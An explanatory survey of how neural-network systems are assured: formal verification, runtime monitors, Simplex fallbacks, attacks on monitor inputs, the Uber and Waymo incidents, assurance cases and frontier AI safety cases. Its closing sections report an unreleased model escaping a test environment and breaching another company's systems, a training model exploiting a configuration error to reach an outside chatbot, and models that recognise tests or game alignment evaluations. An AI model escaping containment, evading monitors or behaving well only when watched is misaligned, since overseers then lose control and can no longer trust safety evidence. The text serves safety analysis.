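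The case for formal verification starts with the limits of testing, which are worse for a highly capable system because it might behave differently when it is no longer being tested. Engineers already use models to calculate safety margins for bridges and nuclear plants instead of waiting for failures. A network could write a plan or a small control program, and the verifier would check only that, so nobody would need to understand or verify the huge network itself. The work should become cheaper as AI gets better at writing models and proofs.

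Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that the promise of formal verification is overstated. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as the model describes that world accurately. The harms people fear most, such as an engineered disease, involve human bodies and societies that nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Dickson also doubts that AI will remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

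Supporters can answer that a model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, a proof that assumes the weakest plausible brakes and the longest plausible reaction times also holds for every milder case. Critics can reply that caution works only for dangers that somebody thought to include.

Bak and Tran's aircraft study shows both the value and the limits of modelling a network's surroundings. Their simple model of two aircraft exposed collisions that years of proofs about single pieces of advice had not ruled out, so such modelling is worth the effort even when the model is crude. But if they had proved the system safe, the proof would have depended on the assumption that the other pilot never turns.

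Dickson's objection seems right for open-ended systems whose effects depend on how people respond, but much weaker for machines with a narrow task and well-understood physics. Engineers could plausibly prove that a robotaxi's planning software never drives too fast to stop within the stretch of road the sensors report as clear. They have no comparable way to prove that those reports are correct, because the reports depend on the network that detects pedestrians.

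## Monitoring in use and falling back to something safer

Nobody can prove in advance that a network will detect every pedestrian, but a system can look for signs of error while the network is running. A runtime monitor checks each decision, such as the output for one camera frame or one scan, and signals when that output should not be trusted. Surveillance after release looks across many decisions, over weeks or years, for trends that no single decision reveals, such as a rising number of missed tumours. A runtime monitor can prevent a particular accident. Surveillance usually helps only after some errors have happened, but it can expose faults that the monitor missed.

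An alarm is useful only if something safer can take over, such as a simpler controller, a person or a procedure for stopping.

### What a monitor can watch

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, a survey by Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), classifies monitors by whether they watch a network's outputs, inputs or internal values.

Output monitors are the simplest because they need no access to the inside of the network. Many use the network's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen label. The toy X-ray network wrongly labels the input (0.1, 1) "no pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.67. Sending every scan with a confidence below 0.8 to a radiologist would catch this error and let through the correct answer for (0, 1), which has a confidence of 0.88.

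Now suppose all the training values lay between 0 and 1, and a faulty scanner sends the input (10, 1). The scores become 164 for "no pneumonia" and 0 for "pneumonia", so the network's confidence is 1 to more than 70 decimal places. The network is most confident about the input that least resembles its training data, a tendency that Schotschneider and colleagues name as the main limitation of output monitors. Other output monitors run the network several times, with small changes to the image or with random neurons switched off, and raise an alarm if the answers vary.

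An input monitor can use a second network that compresses ordinary images and rebuilds them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers an alarm. According to the survey, input monitors work well for obvious anomalies but less well for subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions.

One kind of internal monitor records the range of each hidden neuron's values during training and raises an alarm when a value falls outside it. In the toy network, the first hidden neuron computes 4*x*₁ + *x*₂, which cannot exceed 5 if both inputs are between 0 and 1. The faulty scan gives 41, so the monitor catches it. Schotschneider and colleagues rate internal monitors highest against ordinary errors, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial attacks, but many need a lot of computing power.

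The survey concludes that no single monitor covers every risk. The evidence comes mostly from research datasets. Half of the 16 methods in its overview were tested at least partly on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10's tiny photographs, and none were tested on medical images.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a car's camera records one million frames, of which 100 are unfamiliar. A monitor catches 95% of the unfamiliar frames and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others.

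| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar frames | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar frames | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| Total | 50,090 | 949,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are right, or about one in 527. In general, if a fraction *r* of frames is unfamiliar, the monitor catches a fraction *d* of them, and *a* is its false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*a*).

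When *r* is tiny, false alarms outnumber real ones even if the monitor is accurate. At ten frames a second, a million frames last about 28 hours, so this monitor would raise an alarm every two seconds. A car that braked hard each time would endanger the traffic behind it, and a person who had to respond to each alarm would soon start ignoring them.

For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.0095%. The developer can lower the rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but it then misses more unfamiliar frames. Alternatively, the car could wait for three alarms in a row before responding. If the frames were independent, this would cut the false alarm rate to 0.0125% and still catch 86% of the unfamiliar frames. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever caused one false alarm will often cause the next two. Waiting also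 uses up time the car may need for braking.

Whether a 5% false alarm rate is acceptable depends on the fallback. If a hospital used a monitor with these rates to send scans to a radiologist, the radiologist would have to read about 5% of the scans, nearly all of them unnecessarily. That extra work may be reasonable if it catches serious errors, but the same monitor would be useless for triggering emergency stops.

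### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The calculation counts an alarm as correct if the frame is unfamiliar, but safety depends on whether the network's output is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors by how many wrong outputs they catch.

The toy network gets (0.1, 1) wrong, but its internal values stay well within their normal ranges, so the monitor that caught the faulty scan misses this error. And if the faulty scan came from a healthy patient, the monitor flagged a correct answer, "no pneumonia", because the input was unfamiliar.

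Suppose a network reads 1,000 scans, 50 of them from an unfamiliar scanner, and makes 10 errors on those 50 and 30 on the rest. A detector that flags every unfamiliar scan and no others raises 50 alarms. Forty of those alarms are for scans the network read correctly, and the detector misses 30 of the network's 40 errors. A developer who tested only how well the detector recognises unfamiliar scans would report a perfect score.

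In experiments on popular image datasets, Guérin and colleagues found that testing monitors only on unfamiliar inputs can be misleading in this way. They also found that removing erroneous samples from the training data produces better monitors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard and points out that networks often misclassify some of their own training examples. A monitor that learns what is normal from those examples may treat the conditions that lead to errors as normal too.

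It is better to judge a monitor by the wrong outputs it catches than by the unfamiliar inputs it detects, but wrong outputs are harder to detect. The monitor has to recognise an error without access to the right answer, and its developer needs examples of errors, including kinds nobody has seen yet. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only the training data. A sensible compromise is to use unfamiliarity as one warning sign and measure success by the errors caught.

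The type of unfamiliar input also affects what the system should do next. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network has no category for dogs. The network cannot give a correct answer, so the fallback must not depend on getting a better one. A backup sensor may help if a camera is faulty, but it will not solve the problem if a network trained in summer fails to recognise pedestrians in winter clothes.

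### The Simplex architecture

A monitor can also ignore the network's output and check whether the whole system is still in a state that a simpler controller could keep safe. This is the idea behind the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, here a neural network, normally runs the system, although nobody has shown that it is safe. A safe controller is simple enough to check by conventional methods and often just stops the machine. A monitor selects which of the two is in control.

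The monitor must switch while the safe controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a car's safe controller only brakes. If the car is travelling at speed *v*, the brakes respond after a delay *t* and they slow the car at a rate *a*, then the car can stop in time only if

distance to the obstacle > *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 30 miles an hour, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 15.5 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to the safe controller before an obstacle is that close. A laser scanner can measure the distance without identifying the obstacle, so the car brakes even for a pedestrian the network does not recognise. Engineers need to verify only the braking program and the switching rule, not the network.

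Nesti and colleagues tested the architecture on a pendulum that the controller had to keep upright and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. They ran the network in an isolated part of the computer so that a delay or cyberattack there could not affect the safe controller. For the pendulum, they calculated the states from which the safe controller could recover. The rover was too complicated for this, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. In both cases, the fallback prevented faults in the learned controller from causing failures. However, a rover is much simpler than a car in traffic. Nesti and colleagues also warn that repeated switching between two controllers can make a system unstable.

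Simplex works best when sensors can measure danger directly. Ferreira and colleagues explain that the rule "do not collide with a human" is easy to apply to an industrial robot, which can compare its braking distance with a laser reading. In more complicated settings, a rule based on raw sensor data can be too cautious or impossible to use. A car that braked for everything within 15.5 metres would stop for parked cars and hedges. To avoid this, it has to identify what is in its path and predict where other road users are heading, which usually requires the network again.

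### When an attacker can deceive the monitor

The Simplex guarantee also assumes that the monitor's measurements are accurate. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) studies what can be done if an attacker alters them. In the paper's simulation, a network estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images, and slight changes to the images make the aircraft leave the runway.

Their safety filter runs a formal verifier on each image as it arrives. The verifier calculates the range of positions the network could have reported for any original image within the attack limit. The filter widens this range to allow for the network's ordinary errors, then checks whether the planned steering is safe for every position in it. If not, the filter chooses the safest steering for the whole range. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway under attack and in 100,000 further simulated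 runs. Each step took about 0.03 seconds.

This avoids one weakness of ordinary robustness proofs, which cover only images close to those already labelled. But the guarantee requires a known limit on the size of the attack and a reliable bound on the network's ordinary errors. Developers have to establish that bound after training, and an unfamiliar image could cause an error that exceeds it. The simulation used images of only 8 by 16 pixels, and the amount of advance calculation grows exponentially with the number of quantities needed to describe the aircraft's motion.

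*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a limit on monitors, using mobile phone networks as its example. If an attacker controls *q* measurements, one type of Simplex monitor can guarantee safety only if the remaining measurements would still show whether the system is safe after any 2*q* were removed. Suppose a car has two distance sensors, and an attacker controls one. If they read 10 metres and 40 metres, the monitor has no way to determine which is right. With three sensors, the two that the attacker doesn't control agree. When there are too few trustworthy measurements, even a perfect monitor must sometimes interrupt a safe system or miss a dangerous one.

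### When the only fallback is a person

A rover can stop safely, but a hospital can't leave a scan unread, because the patient would go undiagnosed. No simple, fully checked program can read the scan instead, so a radiologist has to read it when a monitor rejects the network's output. A lender can fall back on a points-based scorecard, but an application that is unusual for the network may also be unusual for the scorecard, and then a loan officer has to decide.

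Radiologists and loan officers usually have time to make their own assessment, but there have to be enough of them. In the Swedish MASAI trial, screening with AI needed 44% fewer readings by radiologists. If a hospital cut its staff to match and then had to switch the software off, the remaining radiologists would have 79% more readings to do. Since people tend to follow wrong machine advice, the hospital should probably hide the rejected output from radiologists.

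A person supervising an automated car has seconds at most to take over. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

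| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down, where her phone is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle but predicts that she will not enter the car's path |
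| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

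The car detected the pedestrian early enough to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, it was still 74 metres away, and it needed about 29 metres to stop with the strongest braking its software allowed. But each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. These were engineers' design choices, and the NTSB does not blame the crash on a neural network.

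Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the system relied on the operator to take over but did not alert her. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. She had needed about a second to go from looking up to turning the wheel, so even an attentive person could not have responded to the alert in time. The system was also designed not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision. By a rough calculation, full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car to below 20 mph.

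The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that an attentive operator would probably have avoided it or made it less severe. This suggests that human fallback can work. But the NTSB also describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars and rarely checked the recordings of the one who remained.

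The car had a simpler fallback, the collision warning and automatic emergency braking fitted by its manufacturer, Volvo, but Uber disabled these while its own system was driving. After the crash, Uber made them available again, put a second operator back in each car and changed its software to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. A runtime monitor might also have helped, since the changing classifications were a sign that the system could not reliably identify what it had detected. However, it would have raised many false alarms if the classifications of ordinary objects also changed often.

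More time does not guarantee that a person will correct the system. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hit. The system had stopped and requested help, as a good monitor should, but the human fallback failed. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers did little better that morning.

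### The Waymo school bus recall

The Austin incident was one of a series. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses. Waymo told the regulator that it finished updating the software of all affected cars on 17 November. In December, Waymo issued a software recall covering 3,067 cars. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company thought its recent fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, the latest on 12 January.

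On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query covers nearly three-quarters of Waymo's fleet, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

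Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

NHTSA describes the fault as a software defect that could make a car pass a bus after slowing or stopping. A car that stops for a bus has presumably detected something, so the fault could lie in the rules for when it may drive on rather than in a neural network.

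The timing of the incidents is weaker evidence against the remedy than it appears. A school year has about three months before 17 November and six months after it. If the cars passed buses at a constant rate, about two-thirds of a school year's incidents would come after that date. If the remedy halved the rate, about half would. Having most incidents after that date is therefore compatible with some improvement, especially if the fleet was driving more by then, but it is hard to reconcile with a remedy that worked almost completely from the start.

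Waymo's figure has a weakness too, because a violation does not always lead to a citation. Bot Mutiny reports that NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district, far fewer than the 24 violations the district counted in about five months. A similar period of school days without any violations would be strong evidence of improvement. To judge the remedy properly, the regulator needs the rate of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after each update.

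### Drift at hospitals and lenders

Monitoring worked in Austin partly because a car passing a school bus can be seen at once, and the bus in the January incident had cameras that film passing cars. Hospitals and lenders often have to wait months or years to learn whether a network was right, so they also watch for drift, a gradual change in the network's inputs or outputs.

Lenders commonly measure drift with the population stability index. They divide credit scores into bands and compare the share of applicants in each band when they built the model, *e*ᵢ, with the share now, *n*ᵢ:

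index = Σ (*n*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) ln(*n*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ).

Suppose five bands each originally held 20% of applicants and now hold 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The index is about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. This value falls between the two, so the lender should look for the cause.

A hospital can track the share of scans from each scanner that its network flags. If the network normally flags 10% but flags 14% of the next 1,000 scans from one scanner, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital can then check that scanner without waiting to learn which patients were ill.

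Drift figures do not measure errors, however. More flagged scans may mean that more patients are ill, and a network can become less accurate without any visible drift. If a recession makes people with the same incomes and credit histories more likely to default, applicants' scores may stay the same even though they now understate the risk.

A lender discovers such errors only when borrowers miss payments. If it grants 6,000 loans a month and judges each one after a year, it will have granted about 72,000 loans before it has full results for the first month. Early missed payments can give some warning, but they don't show which refused applicants would have repaid.

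In medicine, the missing outcomes are mostly those of patients the network cleared. Suppose 10,000 women are screened, 60 have cancer, and a network working alone catches 48. Follow-up tests soon confirm those 48, but the other 12 women go home with a normal result. Their cancers may appear a year or two later, perhaps at another hospital. Suppose the network then gets worse and misses 24 of the 60 cancers in the next 10,000 women. The hospital sees 36 confirmed cancers instead of 48. A count that low would occur by chance about one time in 20 even if nothing had changed, so the hospital could easily overlook a doubling of the miss rate.

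One remedy is to check a random sample of the cases whose outcomes would otherwise be unknown, much as physicians in Utah's acne pilot check a weekly sample of prescriptions. For rare diseases, the sample has to be very large. If radiologists reread 500 of the roughly 9,500 cleared scans, the sample would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 12 missed cancers. Linking the hospital's records to a cancer registry would find more of the missed cases, but only after a delay.

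Random checks work better for lenders, because defaults are much more common than cancers. If a lender approved 1,000 randomly chosen applicants whom its model would have refused, and 15% defaulted, it would know the default rate among all such applicants to within about two percentage points. But it would also have made 150 bad loans and left those borrowers with debts they could not repay.

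## Assurance cases: combining the evidence into a decision

Tests, proofs and monitors each provide part of the evidence about a network, but someone still has to decide whether the evidence as a whole justifies using the network. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can check it. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. British law has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the 1990s, after a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

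A good assurance case has five parts. For the X-ray network, the claim might be that it is acceptably safe for sorting scans in an emergency department. The context specifies the hospital, the patients, the scanners and the software version, and defines "acceptably safe". The evidence includes test results and monitoring records, and the argument explains why they support the claim. Finally, the case states any remaining doubts, such as a shortage of children among the test patients.

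Test results usually come without an argument that they show the system is safe. A 95% detection rate, for example, supports the claim that a system is safe to use in a hospital only if the test patients resemble the hospital's own and missing 5% of cases is tolerable there. An assurance case puts the argument in writing, so someone has to defend both assumptions.

### A fragment for a pedestrian detector

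Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its pedestrian detection is acceptably safe in one city. It defines this as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian at most once in a million miles, on streets with a 30 mph limit and no snow. If a car has to brake for a pedestrian about once every 100 miles, the target allows one failure in 10,000 such encounters.

The car has a neural network that detects pedestrians and a separate controller that brakes when a laser scanner finds anything close ahead. The company divides its claim as follows.

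| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses at most 1% of pedestrians in every age group, by day and by night | 300 recorded encounters for each group and time of day, with no misses | The recordings come from only a few junctions |
| Slight changes in brightness do not hide a pedestrian | Proofs for 1,000 labelled images | The proofs cover only similar images |
| The laser controller fails at most 1% of the time | 300 track tests with dummies, with no failures | No dummy stepped out from behind a van |
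| The city still resembles the test conditions | Drift monitoring and weekly checks of sampled recordings | A new kind of change may go unnoticed |
| The network and the laser controller fail independently | None | Heavy rain could defeat both |

The first and third sub-claims follow from the rule of three. The proofs add less, and Newcomb and Ochoa found limited real-world validation in the formal methods research they reviewed.

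The conclusion depends on the last sub-claim, but no evidence supports it. If both systems fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 encounters, which just meets the target. With a correlation of 0.1, they fail together about once in 900. A fleet driving 100,000 miles a week would then have a joint failure about once a week instead of once every ten weeks.

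Testing the joint failure rate directly would take 30,000 encounters without a failure. The structure of the argument suggests a cheaper test, because

chance that both fail = chance that the network fails × chance that the laser controller fails when the network has failed.

The company can collect 300 situations in which the network missed a pedestrian, recreate them on a track and test whether the laser controller brakes. If it always does, the second factor is at most 1%, whatever the correlation. The company may have to take some of these situations from simulations or older versions of the network, and the current version may not fail in the same way. Alternatively, it could narrow the context by keeping its cars off the road in heavy rain.

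### What AMLAS adds for machine learning

A general assurance case does not specify what evidence a trained network needs. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method for identifying that evidence, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, each with its own activities and a template for the corresponding part of the argument.

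| Stage | What the developer must show for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Scoping | Which of the car's safety requirements depend on the network |
| Safety requirements | A measurable version of each, such as a maximum miss rate at 50 metres |
| Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements |
| Learning | The choice of network and training method is justified, and the network does well on internal tests |
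| Verification | The network meets each requirement on data its developers did not use |
| Deployment | It still meets them inside the car, and the car can cope with its errors |

AMLAS lets engineers trace a requirement such as "detect children in the rain" to data and tests, since they cannot trace it to particular weights. This requirement calls for pictures of children in the rain for both training and verification. If only 2.9% of the pedestrians in the data are children, as in the street photographs that Li and colleagues labelled, engineers can discover the shortage before training starts.

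The method gives no rule for how many pictures are enough, so the developer has to justify a number and a reviewer has to judge it. It also starts from the safety requirements of the whole car, so an omission there affects every later stage. Uber's designers had overlooked people crossing away from a crosswalk, so a detector could have met all its requirements and the car could still have hit the pedestrian in Tempe.

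### What the rules require in December 2026

Carmakers have long followed ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of electronic systems in vehicles. It grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. The most serious hazards require the strictest development practices. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports on workshops where Swedish automotive experts confirmed that the standard was a poor fit for deep networks. The software checks in ISO 26262 include code inspection and code coverage, which reveal little about trained weights.

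Two newer documents address this gap. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires a full safety case and an independent assessment of it. It sets no maximum crash rate, so the company must define acceptable risk and defend that definition. After release, the company must also track measurements that could prove its claims wrong. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends carmakers' existing standards to AI and covers data, testing, monitoring and the assurance argument. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

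Retraining a neural network can alter every weight, which the FDA's planned-change rules address for medical devices. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise future changes in advance by submitting a plan. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, the maker of an X-ray network could plan to retrain it for new scanners and release the result only if it still catches 95% of pneumonias. If the FDA authorised the plan, the maker could make that change without a new application, while a change outside the plan might require one. Submitting a plan is optional, and the FDA's guidance on writing one is not binding, but a manufacturer that uses an authorised plan has to follow it.

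Bank supervisors treat a faulty model mainly as a risk to the bank. The 2011 US guidance SR 11-7 set the pattern by calling for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who are independent enough to get a model changed. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The Authority expects these banks to list all their models, rank them by risk and have them independently validated. The statement is supervisory guidance, not legislation, but a bank that ignores it can expect trouble from its supervisor. A model can pass such a review and still treat some applicants unfairly, which is a matter for credit and discrimination law.

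The EU's AI Act is law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Providers will have to manage risks, check their data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and make their systems suitably accurate and robust. The Act specifically mentions data poisoning and adversarial examples. Cars fall mostly under separate EU rules for approving vehicles.

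| Rules | Do they require an argument that the system is safe? | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes | Voluntary |
| FDA planned-change rules | In part, for the planned changes | Optional plan under a binding law |
| SS1/23 for UK banks | No, but independent validators must test the model's assumptions | Supervisory guidance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Not as a single safety case | Law, but not yet in application |

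The AI Act will require much of the evidence that belongs in an assurance case, but a provider could assemble all the required documents without explaining how they together show that the system is acceptably safe.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, should have identified this danger.

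An independent review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. The people preparing the actual safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to discount contrary evidence. A long safety case can make this worse, because few reviewers have time to find a weak step in hundreds of pages.

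Defenders of the method recommend independent challenge and stating doubts explicitly. In eliminative argumentation, an approach developed at Carnegie Mellon University, the people making the case list reasons why each claim might be false and gain confidence only by ruling them out. The robotaxi company would have to show that rain does not make both its systems fail, instead of waiting for a critic to ask.

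These remedies are sensible, but the Nimrod case had versions of both. The review found that the independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, had failed to do its job properly. The open hazards were unresolved doubts. Raising challenges and doubts helps only if someone has the authority and the duty to withhold approval until the serious doubts are resolved. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have the people who operate the equipment write them, and rename them "risk cases".

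### Whether assurance cases reduce accidents

It is hard to test whether assurance cases make systems safer, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose researchers could assign half of an industry's projects to use assurance cases, and the cases halved the number of accidents. The researchers would need about 37 accidents in the group without cases and 19 in the group with them to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with 95% confidence. No industry would willingly wait for that many accidents. Before-and-after comparisons are easier but less convincing, because an industry that adopts safety cases after a disaster usually makes other reforms at the same time.

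William Greenwell and colleagues surveyed real safety arguments in 2006 and compiled the recurring fallacies they found into a checklist for reviewers. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for calculating how much confidence an assurance argument deserves, and found that each could give implausible answers. This is a reason to distrust any single confidence figure. Neither study shows that assurance cases lower accident rates. There is better evidence that a well-made case exposes gaps, as in the robotaxi example, but this helps only if someone then fills them.

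### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

The robotaxi company can describe its city and streets, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all its uses in advance, because customers may use the same model to write software, answer medical questions or run a laboratory. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adapts the method to the most capable models, with four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Such a case can concentrate on catastrophic outcomes instead of covering every use. The developer can argue that the model cannot cause these outcomes, that safeguards would prevent them, or that the model would not use its capabilities to cause them.

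The simplest argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause harm, but it fails if the developer underestimates the model. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports an explanation from OpenAI's chief scientist that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring might have revealed that mistake.

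OpenAI proposed its first guidelines for safety cases on 28 September. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

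OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is inadequate, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

An incident on 20 September shows why each step of such an argument needs its own evidence. A model in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The incident therefore supports a claim of quick detection but not one of quick intervention. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an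 order to stop, not counting the time needed to detect a problem.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic began publishing arguments of this kind in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through their own actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

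Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It judges that each of these shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

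Several weak pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 1, and each of the four pieces cuts them by a factor of three. The odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. But if all four share the same weakness, they may count as little more than one piece, which would leave the probability near 25%. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could create this shared weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than it believes, and METR (2026) raised a similar concern in March about the company's tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

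On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tentatively agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

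A claim can be true even when the case for it is poor, just as an untested car may happen to be safe. But METR's main reason for agreeing that catastrophic risk was low will weaken as models improve. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that this risk was low for the July models, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

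The two reviews also differed in how much the reviewers could check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions. For the November review, METR saw a lot of other non-public data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. A reviewer who sees only the developer's argument can find flaws in its reasoning but will have trouble noticing what evidence the developer left out.

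Even with better access, safety is hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game such tests.

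Much of this remains voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework linking its practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to meet legal duties. An offshore oil operator in Britain can't start work until a regulator accepts its safety case. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may examine decisions about a model, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees those decisions.

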